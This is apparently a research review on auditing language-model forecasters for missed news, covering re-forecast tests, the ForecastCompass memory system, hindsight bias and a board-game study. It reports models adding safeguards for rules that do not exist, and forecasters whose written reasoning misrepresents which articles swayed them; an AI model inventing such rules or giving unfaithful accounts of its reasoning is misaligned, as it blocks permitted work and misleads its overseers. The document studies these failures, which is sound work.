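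*The Corroboration Illusion* (2026) includes two controls that a re-forecast test could use. One reruns the forecaster with only the random seed changed, which moved a small Qwen model's probability by 6 points on average. The other adds five balanced articles to each question, because any relevant text may shift a forecast a little. An article's effect is more convincing if it clearly exceeds the shifts from both controls.

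A forecaster's explanation can be misleading about which articles it relied on, so reading it is not a reliable substitute for running the forecast again. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) removed one news article at a time from the prompts for 354 questions, 1,303 removals in all, and averaged three runs for each version. The probability moved by more than 5 points in 460 cases. In 107 of those (23%), the written reasoning changed no more than it would between ordinary reruns.

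A reviewer that studies the reasoning will overlook some articles that affected the forecast. But Sarfati and colleagues measured how far each forecast moved and did not check whether it moved in the right direction. To check that, a re-forecast test needs the loss, which depends on the outcome.

### How one outcome can mislead

Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 30% chance but has missed a sound article that should lower the forecast to 20%, the true probability given all the evidence. If the event then happens, adding the article raises the squared error from 0.49 to 0.64, so the test marks a good article as harmful.

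The average over both possible outcomes gives the opposite answer:

| Outcome | Probability | Squared error at 30% | Squared error at 20% | Test result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens | 20% | 0.49 | 0.64 | −0.15 |
| Event doesn't happen | 80% | 0.09 | 0.04 | +0.05 |
| Expected value | | 0.17 | 0.16 | +0.01 |

The article lowers the expected error from 0.17 to 0.16, but the test gives a result with the wrong sign one time in five. More runs won't correct the sign, because every run uses the same outcome, so even a thousand runs would only estimate the wrong-signed result, −0.15, more precisely.

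*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) removes luck from the score by using artificial evidence for which the correct probability can be calculated exactly. The score is the squared distance between the forecast and that probability. Nobody can calculate the correct probability for real news, so a test on real news has to score forecasts against outcomes and average over many of them to even out the luck.

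That can take many forecasts. In the example, the results average 0.01 with a standard deviation of 0.08, so it would take about 256 independent forecasts for the expected average to be two standard errors above zero. Larger effects take far fewer. If the article should lower the forecast from 30% to 5%, and 5% is correct, about 12 forecasts would be enough.

The test is also less reliable when the reviewer has been given the outcome, because it will tend to flag articles that point towards what happened. Showing the forecaster such an article moves its forecast towards the outcome and reduces its error, and a misleading article can do this as easily as a sound one. A lower error on the original outcome is therefore weak evidence that the flag was right, since it mostly reflects the reviewer's access to that outcome.

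### Averaging over comparable forecasts

The solution is to test the flag on other forecasts. An article about a smelter closing for a weekend won't be relevant to 256 questions, so the test has to cover a type of article, such as announcements of large industrial shutdowns, or the rule that would select such articles. The tester should define the type before seeing the results. Otherwise, it's tempting to exclude articles that didn't help by calling them a different type.

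The forecasts also have to be reasonably independent. A day of electricity demand contains 48 half-hours, but one heatwave can affect all of them, so they provide far less evidence than 48 independent tests. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates variation between runs from variation between questions. Extra runs reduce only the variation between runs. Once that is small, it is more useful to add questions and forecast each one with and without the type of article being tested.

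Work outside forecasting suggests that testing on other cases is worth the trouble. Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Remember?*, studied agents that carry out tasks on websites and in apps, and that write themselves lessons after each task. When the agents kept lessons just because they improved the original task, errors could build up in memory. The proposed remedy tests each lesson on three sets of cases:

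- 8 cases in which the lesson should help
- 16 cases designed to catch it being applied too broadly
- 16 tasks that the agent could already do

In one run, 104 of 380 candidate lessons passed. Another 101 helped enough in the cases they were meant for but failed the test as a whole. On average, these lessons failed in 23% of the cases designed to catch overuse. A similar rule for missed news might add useful storm warnings before major storms but also fill the prompt with weather stories on calm days, and it would pass a test that covered only stormy days.

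Tang and colleagues also tried letting a language model decide which lessons to keep. Success rates fell from 39.8% to 36.7% on one set of web tasks and from 78.8% to 74.1% on a set of app tasks. These drops are modest, but they are a reason to doubt the final stage of Zhang and colleagues' system, which lets a language model overrule a measurement.

Testing a lesson on cases other than the one it came from should work for forecasting too, but it will probably take more cases. A program can check whether an agent completed a web task, and good actions usually succeed, but a good forecast often looks bad after a single outcome, so eight cases would rarely be enough.

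### What a positive result means

A positive average over many comparable forecasts shows that this type of article helps this forecaster, given these instructions and this other evidence. Someone running the system needs to know this when deciding whether to change the selection rules. The result is also useful as part of an answer key for grading reviewers.

A better score on the second run doesn't show that a competent forecaster should have used the article. Suppose a model habitually overestimates the chance that new laws will pass. Any gloomy article about parliament might lower its forecasts and improve its score, even if the article contained nothing new to a competent forecaster. A control with equally gloomy but uninformative articles would help detect this.

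A negative result is just as ambiguous, because the forecaster may have misread a good article. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* attributes some of the harm from recent news to models relying on rumours or giving the latest events too much weight. An article that doesn't help one model may help a better one. Running the test with several capable forecasters would make it easier to tell whether the article was useless or the model used it badly, although models with similar training may make the same mistakes.

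The test also can't show that the article was available in time. An article published after the event would probably improve the forecast the most, so the date check has to come first.

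## ForecastCompass: comparing a forecast with an analysis written after the outcome

ForecastCompass, the memory system that Chang and colleagues built for forecasting events, also learns from many forecasts at once, but it combines reviews of those forecasts instead of rerunning them with and without an article. By default, the same language model forecasts, reviews and writes the lessons. It gets different instructions and more information when reviewing than when forecasting.

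### From a missed article to a stored factor

The system works in five steps:

1. The forecaster names up to five factors that should drive the outcome, searches the web and gives probabilities. Its search stops a week before the question resolves.
2. After the question resolves, the model works through it again with no date limit on the search.
3. The reviewer compares the two attempts, with the true answer in view. It lists missing factors, misleading signals and calibration errors, which are cases of too much or too little confidence.
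4. A further prompt summarises these lists for a batch of questions of the same type, and leaves out anything that came up in only one event.
5. A final prompt revises the memory for that type of question.

One part of the memory for each question type lists factors to look for, with their usual effect on the forecast, and the other gives advice on setting probabilities. The system sorted ten weeks of questions from one benchmark into 53 types, such as who will win a team sports match.

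Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that fuel prices will pass a certain level, and a refinery fire then pushes them over it. The reviewer finds an early report of the fire that the forecaster never read. Recording that the forecaster missed this article would help little with the next forecast, because the same refinery is unlikely to burn again. The reviewer's instructions rule out factors that are named entities, search queries or thresholds, so it has to write something more general. The fire is invented, but the published memory for commodity prices contains a suitable entry, "Refining capacity, outages, and regional throughput constraints", with a note that large outages make higher prices more likely. The next forecaster with a fuel question reads this before choosing its factors, and may search for outages.

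The general version is more useful but harder to prove wrong. Someone could check the claim about the article against the forecaster's search results, but the claim that outages affect fuel prices is true whether or not the forecaster missed anything. A language model could have written that claim without reading any forecasts, so a good list of factors is weak evidence that the reviewer diagnosed the individual errors correctly.

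### What pooling can filter out

Pooling is a sensible defence against lessons drawn from a single piece of bad luck, such as those Nakayashiki studied. Suppose the review of question i rates the importance of a factor as

rᵢ = m + b + eᵢ

where m is the factor's true importance, b is an error that all the reviews share and eᵢ is an error specific to that question. The average over n reviews is

m + b + (1/n) Σ eᵢ

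If the specific errors eᵢ are independent and average zero, the last term shrinks as n grows, but the shared error b stays the same size. A freak refinery fire, for example, contributes to eᵢ. The same model writes every review and is given the outcome each time, so a tendency to find a warning sign in whatever came before the outcome contributes to b.

The published memory for team sports includes advice on when a forecast should "collapse toward a recorded outcome", which may be an example of a shared error. A forecaster whose search stops a week before the question resolves should rarely find a final score, but an analysis with no date limit will often include one. Advice about final scores could therefore recur across many reviews and pass the filter. The memory also includes a warning against relying on evidence from after the cut-off, which limits the effect of any such error.

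The filter for one-off accidents is also fairly weak, because a lesson needs support from only two events, whatever the size of the batch. Suppose reviewers wrongly name a factor in 5% of reviews, independently of each other. The chance that it comes up at least twice is about 2% in a batch of 5 events and 26% in a batch of 20. Events from the same week may not be independent, since one refinery fire could affect both a question about petrol and one about diesel. Once a factor is in memory, it tends to stay, because the reviewer must keep it unless at least two suggestions count against it.

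Repeating the comparison and revision on the same questions can make forecasts on new questions worse. Chang and colleagues tried one to four rounds on an initial week of questions from the FutureX benchmark, then tested each version of the memory on the following week. With four rounds instead of one, the Brier score improved from 0.213 to 0.190 on the initial week but worsened from 0.254 to 0.308 on the following week. The extra rounds seem to have fitted the memory too closely to questions whose answers the reviewer already knew. The researchers chose two rounds for FutureX, the number with the best score on the following week.

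Hiding the outcome from the reviewer addresses the shared error more directly. In *Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents* (Wei, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a model forecasts the same open question several times and compares the attempts to look for missed factors. In four comparisons of 28 or 35 questions each, scores rose by 9 to 13 points more with the stored guidance than with repeated forecasting alone. The outcome can't bias these reviews because nobody knows it yet, but the reviewer may still mistake newly published news for something the earlier forecast missed.

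In *Evolving with Open Worlds*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026) wait for outcomes when training their forecasting model but hide those outcomes from the model that judges its behaviour. Written lessons from 262 forecasts lowered their system's Brier score from 0.135 to 0.122. Evidently, a reviewer can produce at least some useful lessons without knowing the outcome.

### How much the forecasts improved

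Chang and colleagues tested ForecastCompass on two benchmarks of real events. Prophet Arena takes its questions from prediction markets, and FutureX collects questions from the web every week. The forecasters were GPT-5-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash, both from 2025. The memory started with one week of resolved questions, and each later week's forecasts could use only lessons from earlier weeks.

The table shows average Brier scores over the next four weeks. Each score is the sum of the squared errors for every possible answer, so on a yes-or-no question it is twice the Brier score defined earlier. Reflexion is a standard method in which a model writes itself a lesson after seeing how each attempt turned out.

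| Method | Prophet Arena, GPT-5-mini | Prophet Arena, Gemini | FutureX, GPT-5-mini | FutureX, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent, no memory | 0.150 | 0.202 | 0.241 | 0.266 |
| Analysis after the outcome | 0.109 | 0.187 | 0.197 | 0.241 |
| Reflexion | 0.150 | 0.196 | 0.203 | 0.252 |
| ForecastCompass, initial memory only | 0.083 | 0.134 | 0.203 | 0.243 |
| ForecastCompass, weekly updates | 0.075 | 0.118 | 0.187 | 0.216 |

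ForecastCompass had the best average in every column. The first of the four weeks was also used to choose the number of revision rounds, which gives ForecastCompass an advantage in that week. Without it, its average with GPT-5-mini would fall from 0.157 to 0.078 on Prophet Arena and from 0.218 to 0.175 on FutureX.

Chang and colleagues also resampled the questions to get 95% intervals for the improvement over the plain agent. The improvement was 0.076 on Prophet Arena (interval 0.056 to 0.092) and 0.026 on FutureX (0.002 to 0.044). The FutureX figure is about half the improvement in the table, probably because the table weights each week equally and the resampling weights each question equally. The FutureX interval also nearly reaches zero, which is hard to reconcile with the reported p-value of less than 0.001. Over six further weeks of FutureX, ForecastCompass averaged 0.196 and the plain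 agent 0.227, which makes a real improvement more believable.

These intervals account for uncertainty from the choice of questions but not for random variation in building the memory. A second memory built from the same forecasts might contain different factors and score differently.

Market prices may account for much of the large gain on Prophet Arena. The memory for team sports includes an instruction to start from the market's probabilities, after removing the bookmaker's margin. That's good advice, but it doesn't depend on working out which news a forecast missed. A plain agent with this one instruction would be a useful comparison. The instruction might also explain why the initial memory, with no weekly updates, already achieved most of the Prophet Arena gain.

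Another test measured the effects of the factors and the advice on probabilities separately. On FutureX with GPT-5-mini, the score was 0.207 with only the advice, 0.205 with only the factors and 0.187 with both. The advice alone produced more than half of the total gain, and adding the factors, the part closest to a missed-news check, improved the score by another 0.020.

### What the analysis after the outcome adds

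The second row of the table shows how the analysis written after the outcome scores as a forecast, although nobody could use it as one because it draws on evidence from after the event. In the first column it scored 0.109, against 0.150 for the plain agent. Chang and colleagues warn that this score is not an upper bound on how well a forecaster could do, since hindsight bias and overconfidence can distort the analysis's probabilities. ForecastCompass beat the analysis in all four columns without using any evidence from after the outcome.

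An agent that reliably found the results would score close to zero, however biased it was. On a yes-or-no question, a score of 0.109 corresponds to giving the correct answer a probability of about 77%. Either the search often failed to find the result, or the model didn't use it well. In one of the later FutureX weeks, the analysis scored worse than the plain agent, at 0.242 against 0.225.

This makes the analysis an unreliable reference for deciding what a forecaster missed. The reviewer's prompt partly accounts for this. If the second attempt isn't close to the truth either, the reviewer should note that the missing signal may be hard to capture and not count it as a clear gap. Wang and colleagues' prompt for finding missed news has no such instruction.

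Chang and colleagues tested whether the analysis helps later forecasts by adding it to Reflexion, so that the model could learn from its original forecast, the outcome and the new analysis. On FutureX, the average Brier score improved from 0.203 to 0.198. The calibration error, which is the average gap between how confident the forecaster was and how often it was right, fell from 0.222 to 0.211.

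That gain is very small, a 0.005 (2.5%) fall in the Brier score, which is about a tenth of the difference between the plain agent and ForecastCompass. The score improved in two weeks and worsened in two. This comparison has no interval, but the one for Reflexion against the plain agent is about 0.06 wide, so the change could easily be noise. The result on Prophet Arena is more encouraging, with a fall from 0.150 to 0.138 and improvements in each of the last three weeks.

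Chang and colleagues conclude that the analyses are "indeed valuable", but the evidence supports only the weaker claim that they probably help a little. Standard Reflexion is already given the outcome, so the test measures only what a longer explanation adds. The analyses could help more inside ForecastCompass, which organises the lessons better, but the published tests don't include a version of ForecastCompass without the analyses.

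### ForeDreamer's test for new lessons

Chang and colleagues chose not to test each change to the memory separately because, they argue, the mix of topics shifts too much from week to week. In their example, the version of the memory that did best on a fifth of one week's questions was not the best the following week. But the example compares three whole versions on one small sample, so it is a better argument for testing on more questions than for not testing.

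*ForeDreamer* (2026) describes a system that does test its lessons. After a single forecast, an editing model receives the correct answer and proposes adding, changing or removing a lesson, or making no change. The system accepts a proposed change only if it improves forecasts on a small set of resolved questions.

The set is very small, with 5 questions for each Prophet Arena category and 20 for FutureX, and the same questions supply the lessons. Each run makes 60 attempts at improvement, split between these lessons and the procedures for processing search results. With so many attempts on so few outcomes, some useless lessons will probably pass by luck. *Live-Evo* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses an even narrower test, rerunning only the question that produced the lesson and requiring a minimum improvement. Unlike ForeDreamer, ForecastCompass never measures a lesson's effect, but it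 does require a pattern across events, which ForeDreamer doesn't. It would make sense to combine the two by testing pooled lessons on a larger set of separate questions.

ForeDreamer's final results come from questions outside that small set. With Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Flash model, the full system answered 41.1% of FutureX questions correctly, compared with 33.5% when the written lessons didn't evolve. On Prophet Arena, the Brier scores were 0.147 and 0.177, respectively. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers ran the five most promising versions on the test questions and reported the best result. With 188 FutureX test questions, chance alone can move a score by three or four percentage points.

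Neither paper reports checking that the factors its reviewer flagged as missing were available before the cut-off and absent from what the forecaster had read. In the closest check in the ForecastCompass study, GPT-5.2 rated the stored memories for qualities such as accuracy and completeness. The rating prompt contains only the memory, so the ratings can't show whether any particular forecast missed anything.

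This check matters a great deal for ForecastCompass because its second search has no date limit. When the two attempts differ, the second may have found an old article that the forecaster overlooked, found one published after the forecast, or interpreted the same articles better. Only an overlooked old article can be a material omission. A third attempt, with a more thorough search but the original date limit, would help distinguish these cases. If that search also found nothing about the refinery fire, the forecaster probably couldn't have known about it.

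## Lessons from Luck: how a known outcome distorts what a reviewer learns

The reviewers in ForecastCompass and the 2024 news system both have the true answer when they look for missed evidence. People who judge past decisions usually know the outcome too, and since the 1970s psychologists have been measuring how this knowledge affects their judgement.

### People who know the ending

In Fischhoff's 1975 experiments, people read short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as the 1814 war between British forces and the Gurkhas of Nepal, along with several possible outcomes. Readers who were told that one outcome had occurred rated it as more probable than other readers did, even when the report was false. They also changed their view of which details in the account were relevant, which is much the same judgement a missed-news reviewer makes about articles. Most readers didn't notice the effect.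 When Fischhoff asked them to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, they overestimated how much they, and other people, would have known.

Knowing an outcome often raises the probability people assign to it by a fairly modest amount. Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022), in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, tested 90 people on scenarios with two possible outcomes. They gave the outcome an average probability of 49.8% when they didn't know it had happened and 58.9% when it was on the page, even though the instructions had explained hindsight bias and told them to answer as if they didn't know.

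In five studies published in 1988, Baron and Hershey asked students to rate other people's decisions, including a surgeon's choice to operate on a heart patient. The students had all the relevant information the decision-maker had, but they still rated the thinking behind a decision as better when it turned out well than when it turned out badly. Most of the students who were asked agreed that the result shouldn't count, so knowing the principle didn't protect them from this bias.

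Accident investigation is probably the closest human counterpart to a missed-news check, and *Complexity in simulation-based education* notes that safety experts have often named hindsight bias as an obstacle there. *A Qualitative Study Exploring the Role of Hindsight Bias* (Hadjioannou, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) examined a similar kind of professional review, in which groups of doctors in England and Wales discussed a psychiatric case based on a real NHS homicide investigation. The case was identical for every group until halfway through, when each group learned that it had ended in a suicide, a homicide or no adverse incident.

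The doctors kept the management plans they had favoured, but they read the case differently. After hearing about a homicide, they tended to point to passages about risk to others that they had paid less attention to before. Those who heard that nothing bad had happened thought far better of the original plan. These preliminary results show how people can come to see a missed warning in a file they have already read, but they come from discussions and cover only ten people, so they can't show how large the effect is.

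### Language models shown the answer

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models for hindsight bias. The model reads how independent evaluators described some quantity and has to guess their estimate, choosing from 0% to 100% in steps of 10. In a second version, it also learns the true value, which the evaluators didn't know. The score runs from −1 to 1, and a positive score means the model's answer moved towards the true value.

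The average score was 0.33, against 0.01 for answers picked at random. All 20 models scored above zero, from 0.12 for the smallest Llama model to 0.53 for Gemini 1.5 Flash, with GPT-4o at 0.34. Part of this shift may be reasonable, because competent evaluators tend to be roughly right, so the true value is a clue to their estimates. But a missed-news reviewer faces a similar task when it judges what a forecaster could have known, and the same shift would make the forecaster's mistake look more avoidable than it was.

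*Exploring the Psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning* (Almeida et al., 2024) repeated psychology experiments on GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Gemini Pro and Llama 2. One experiment tested how hindsight affects judgements of legal responsibility, and according to Nakayashiki, the effect was much larger in the models than in people. These models, like those in the 20-model test, all date from 2024 or earlier. *Hindsight Bias in Clinical Temporal Reasoning* (Matsuura et al., 2026) found a related shift in models' judgements of medical cases when the models could see a patient's complete timeline, including later events.

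### Choosing facts with the outcome in view

Even if a reviewer gets every probability right, knowing the outcome can still influence which articles it flags. *Frontier Autolab* (2026) describes this problem in a simulation where language models run fictional firms through fifty years of technological change. A judge model writes the briefing for each new era after seeing how the previous one turned out. One briefing for 1990 highlighted the 1989 hypertext proposal from the physics laboratory CERN that led to the World Wide Web. The briefing contained nothing from after 1990, but someone in 1990 would have had little reason to pick this document out of thousands.

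That briefing would pass a check on publication dates, and so would a missed-news flag for an obscure article that became interesting only once the reviewer knew what had happened.

Medical records give some idea of how much easier an answer can be to find when the writer already knew it. In *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, Zhu, Li and Mao (2026) gave four fairly small language models different descriptions of the same 1,053 emergency patients and asked for a diagnosis from a list of 50 groups. The models were right in 25.4% of cases when the description was based mainly on the record made at arrival. They were right in 39.7% with a summary of the kind used in tests of medical AI, and in 45.3% with the history in the hospital's discharge notes. Doctors write discharge notes after the diagnosis, and a language model had written the summaries from such records.

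Deleting the names of diagnoses from every version left the gap unchanged. Other words also pointed to the answer, such as "melena" (black stools caused by internal bleeding). A patient may well have mentioned this symptom on arrival, or a doctor may have written more about it because of the final diagnosis, and the text alone doesn't show which. The arrival records lack the doctor's first interview with the patient, and some of the extra information was probably available at the time, so the gap is an upper limit on the effect of hindsight.

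A list of missed articles has the same ambiguity. Each article may be genuine and published early enough for the forecaster to have used it, yet the selection as a whole may reveal the result.

### A scripted failure and the next decision

None of these experiments tested whether a distorted judgement affected a later decision. Nakayashiki tested this in October 2026, using current models and controlling the luck.

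The study uses 256 invented office tasks, such as exporting sales records or sending invoices. Each task has two tools that do the same job at the same cost. A log lists how often each tool worked over its last 180 to 365 runs. The better tool worked 80% to 93% of the time, and the worse one 50% to 70%. The gap is always wide enough that one more success or failure can't change which tool is better.

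A scripted agent first does the task once, using either the better or the worse tool, and the script makes the attempt either succeed or fail with a temporary error. A language model reads this attempt and writes a lesson from it, following the instructions of ReasoningBank, a published memory system for AI agents. If the attempt failed, the instructions require the model to work out why and how to prevent that in future.

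A fresh session of the same model then chooses a tool for the next run. It sees the log, the result of the previous attempt and one note from memory. The note is either the lesson from that attempt, the lesson from a copy of the attempt with the opposite result, or an irrelevant fact about the task. Eleven models gave 90,084 valid answers. The table shows how often they chose the worse tool after the scripted agent had used the better one.

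| Previous attempt with the better tool | Lesson from that attempt | Irrelevant note |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Failed by chance | 11.6% | 0.4% |

The right-hand column shows that the failure alone hardly affected the models. To isolate the lesson, Nakayashiki subtracts the change in that column from the change in the other one:

(11.6 − 0.1) − (0.4 − 0.1) = 11.2 percentage points

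The 95% interval runs from 9.7 to 12.6. Within each row, the models had the same log and the same report of the previous attempt, so only the note differed. The lesson added no facts either, because it came from an attempt whose result the models already knew. When the models knew about the failure but read the lesson written after a success, they chose the worse tool in only 0.4% of cases.

The effect depended on the lesson appearing with a reported failure. When models read the same failure lesson after a reported success, they chose the worse tool only 0.2% of the time. The experiment didn't test a note that repeats "this tool failed last time" without advice, so some of the effect might come from reading about the failure twice.

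Good luck misled the models much less than bad luck did. After the worse tool had succeeded by chance, models chose it again in 0.4% of cases when given the lesson and 0.3% when given the irrelevant note. One possible reason is that only the failure instructions assume that something went wrong. The asymmetry is a problem for missed-news checks because they mostly examine forecasts that turned out badly.

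### When the record leaves room for doubt

Half of the logs included a sentence explaining that failures were independent one-off events. The effect was 4.2 percentage points with that sentence and 18.1 points without it.

Only the smaller figure represents a clear error. If nobody has ruled out a continuing fault, a recent failure could be a reason to switch tools, although this reasoning rarely appeared when models were given an irrelevant note. Forecasting is closer to this second case, because a reviewer is never told that Sunday's error was bad luck, and nobody could honestly say so.

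Some of the lessons were sensible but could still be misapplied. In one of Nakayashiki's examples, Qwen 3.8 Max wrote that if a backup tool fails, the agent should immediately try the other one in the same run. The next session applied this to its first choice in a new run and picked the worse tool before anything had failed. A rule about news can lose its condition in the same way. "Look for union statements once pay talks have broken down" is reasonable advice, but a forecaster may start giving weight to union statements all year.

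In another version of the test, the memory contained an unexplained order to use the worse tool every time. After the better tool failed by chance, models with this order chose the worse one in 17.6% of cases on average, more than with the lesson. But a model that ignores the order may still follow a lesson. Kimi K3 never chose the worse tool in its 1,024 answers to the order, but it did so in 12.5% of cases after a chance failure when it had read its own lesson. Grok 4.7 behaved similarly. Reviewers attach reasons to their flags, so a test that used only unexplained false instructions could make some forecasters look safer than they are.

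### Changing the instructions

Nakayashiki tried two changes to the instructions for writing lessons. The first adds a three-sentence note on decision quality, with instructions to judge the choice by what was known beforehand and to recommend a different one only if the choice was unsound. The note also states that one outcome is "not by itself evidence that the decision was right or wrong". The second uses the same neutral instruction after successes and failures, and directs the writer to say so if nothing needs to change.

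The next table shows how often each model chose the worse tool after a chance failure of the better one.

| Model | Original instructions | Decision-quality note added | One instruction with a no-change option | Irrelevant note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% | 0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
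| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.1% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3.1% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 11 models | 11.6% | 7.5% | 3.1% | 0.4% |

Models varied widely around this average. Three never made the mistake in these conditions, while Qwen 3.8 Max made it in nearly two out of five cases. Each model read only lessons it had written itself, so the results don't show whether the weaker models wrote worse lessons or followed them too readily. This distinction matters for missed-news systems that use one model to review and another to forecast, as Wang and colleagues did, because the forecaster might misapply even a careful reviewer's advice.

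Both changes helped on average, but neither helped every model. The decision-quality note made little difference to Qwen 3.8 Max and Kimi K3, which improved a lot with the neutral instruction. Grok 4.7 had a lower error rate with the note. Neither change clearly helped Mistral Large 4. The neutral instruction added the option to change nothing and dropped the special instructions for failures, so either or both could explain its larger average benefit.

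Anyone running a missed-news check could easily try these changes, for example by asking the reviewer whether the choice of news was sound at the cut-off time. The results in the table vary, so the new wording is worth testing on the particular models in use.

### Asking a copy that hasn't seen the outcome

A more thorough remedy is to keep the outcome from whoever picks the articles. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) compared withholding information from a model with telling the model to ignore it. They tested two older models, Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1, using a person's race and gender or the user's side in a dispute as the information, but they didn't test known outcomes.

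In the race and gender experiment, the models answered yes-or-no questions about loans, promotions and similar decisions. Christian and Mazor compared each answer with the one the same model gave when the prompt left out race and gender. The table shows the average distance between the two in log-odds. A distance of 0 means that including race and gender made no difference.

| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
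|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Reread a version without them in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the models' answers further from those they gave when actually blind. Some of the average bias for or against particular groups shrank, but the models seem to have predicted poorly how they would have answered blind.

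The successful method showed the model the answer of a separate copy that had never received the information. Both models mostly adopted the copy's answer, which brought them closer to the blind responses than they had been with no instruction, and no significant bias between groups remained. In the disputes, the models accepted the copy's verdict in 85% and 79% of cases. They generally accepted it slightly more often when it favoured the user, so the method reduced the tendency to side with the user but did not remove it.

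People may find it easier than language models do to set a known answer aside. When Salmen and colleagues showed participants a scenario again without the outcome, their average probability estimate dropped from 58.9% back to 49.2%, even though they had just read what happened. With a language model, starting a new session is easy and safer.

For missed news, the separate copy would receive the forecaster's input and the articles available at the cut-off time, but not the outcome or the forecast error. It would then list the articles it would add. If the informed reviewer flags an article that is also on this list, the flag is more credible, because the copy chose the article without knowing the outcome. The reviewer's other flags need other support. The systems that already learn from forecasts without showing the reviewer the outcome suggest that such a copy can find at least some useful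 material.

Hiding the outcome completely takes care. When Christian and Mazor let the models write their own questions to the copy, GPT-4.1 left "he" or "she" in 18% to 33% of its questions, depending on the instruction, and Qwen2.5-7B in 65% to 78%. A program that removes the values would be more reliable than a model asked to redact them. The choice of cases can also reveal the outcome. If a system reviews only its worst forecasts, a copy that receives a 10% forecast can infer that the event probably happened. Mixing in forecasts that turned out well would prevent that inference, but it can't help if the copy remembers the event from its training.

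### A strike that looked predictable

Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that dockworkers will strike at a large port next month, and they do. The reviewer searches the earlier news and finds a union official complaining about pay. Because the reviewer knows about the strike, the complaint looks like a warning that the forecaster missed.

But union officials often complain about pay. Suppose such an article appears before 60% of months with a strike and 55% of months without one. By Bayes' rule, reading it should raise a 10% forecast only to about 11%. The reviewer flags it anyway, and the flag becomes a rule that complaints about pay signal an upcoming strike. The next time an official complains, the forecaster forecasts 30%. If 11% was correct, its expected squared error rises from about 0.10 to 0.13. The original forecast was sound, but the lesson from one unlucky month has made the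 next forecast worse, much as a chance failure turned some of Nakayashiki's models away from the better tool.

The 11.6% figure doesn't carry over to forecasting. Nakayashiki's models made a forced choice between two tools, with a single note in memory. A forecaster gives a probability and may read dozens of articles, which could dilute a bad lesson, but it may also accumulate several. The experiment makes it likely that bad luck can distort stored rules about news, at least with some models, but it doesn't show how often this will happen.

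Reviewers can also overcorrect for luck, because a large error is some evidence of a real omission. Suppose that 20% of the forecasts that give an event a 10% chance have a material omission, and that the event happens half the time in those cases and 10% of the time in the others. Once the event has happened, the chance that the forecast had an omission rises from 20% to about 56%. So it makes sense to look harder at forecasts that went badly wrong, although the outcome is much weaker evidence about which article was missing.

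The case would be different if the union had published a formal strike notice before the cut-off. If such notices precede 90% of strikes but only 1% of months without a strike, one should raise a 10% forecast to about 91%, and a forecaster that never received it has missed something important. Nakayashiki tested the two new instructions only on failures that involved no such information. A reviewer that has learned to attribute surprises to chance might leave out the strike notice.

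## Phantom Guardrails: what a reviewer reports when nothing went wrong

One of the instructions Nakayashiki tested told the lesson writer to say so if nothing needed to change. This instruction helps only if the reviewer can recognise such cases. That ability is hard to test in forecasting because nobody can prove that a forecaster missed nothing. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Phantom Guardrails* by using a simple board game, where a program can prove that nothing went wrong. They are a different group from Wang and colleagues, who built the 2024 news system.

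### An invented rule

The game has a four-by-four board. Each game's record lists four moves and tags each as legal or illegal. A model reads the records of twelve games and can add any of four safeguards to the software that plays. One repairs garbled moves, one adds notes to the board, one blocks moves off the board, and one blocks "a special-rule violation". The last one only acts on illegal castling, which never occurs unless the researchers insert it by hand. If every move is legal, the correct answer is to add no safeguards.

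Five models from the DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM families each reviewed every type of record 12 times. The table shows how often they added the special-rule safeguard.

| Records | Safeguard added |
|---|---|
| Illegal castling inserted | 60 of 60 runs |
| All moves legal, no pattern | 0 of 60 runs |
| All moves legal, some squares played more than once | 15 of 60 runs |

The models made no mistakes with this safeguard in the first two cases. In the third, GLM-5.1 pointed out that one game used square B2 three times and said this "violates the special rule that a cell cannot be played twice". Many board games have a rule like that, but this one doesn't, and every move GLM-5.1 cited was tagged "legal".

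In 12 runs, GLM-5.1 produced 11 of the 15 false fixes. Qwen3.7-Max produced three, DeepSeek-V4-Pro one and the other two models none. The overall rate of 25% therefore describes only Qwen3.7-Max well.

### Three conditions that had to coincide

In a single review, the false fix appeared only when the records contained a pattern that resembled a familiar rule. Planted repeats led to the false fix in 13 of 60 runs. The researchers also planted other patterns, with moves that shared a column, followed a diagonal or stayed in the corners, and none of these led to it in 180 runs.

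The list of rules also had to be open-ended. The original prompt left open whether the game had rules beyond those the tags covered. When the researchers added a note that a legal move broke no rule, "stated or unstated", the count fell from 15 of 60 to 0.

Finally, the instruction had to presuppose failures. The original called the games "failing games" and asked for safeguards that would remove the failures. When a neutral version called them "logged games" and asked which safeguards the records warranted, the count also fell to 0 of 60.

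A result of 0 in 60 is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. The result for GLM-5.1 alone is less certain. Its rate clearly dropped, from 11 of 12 to 0 of 12 with each change, but 12 runs can't rule out a remaining rate of 20%.

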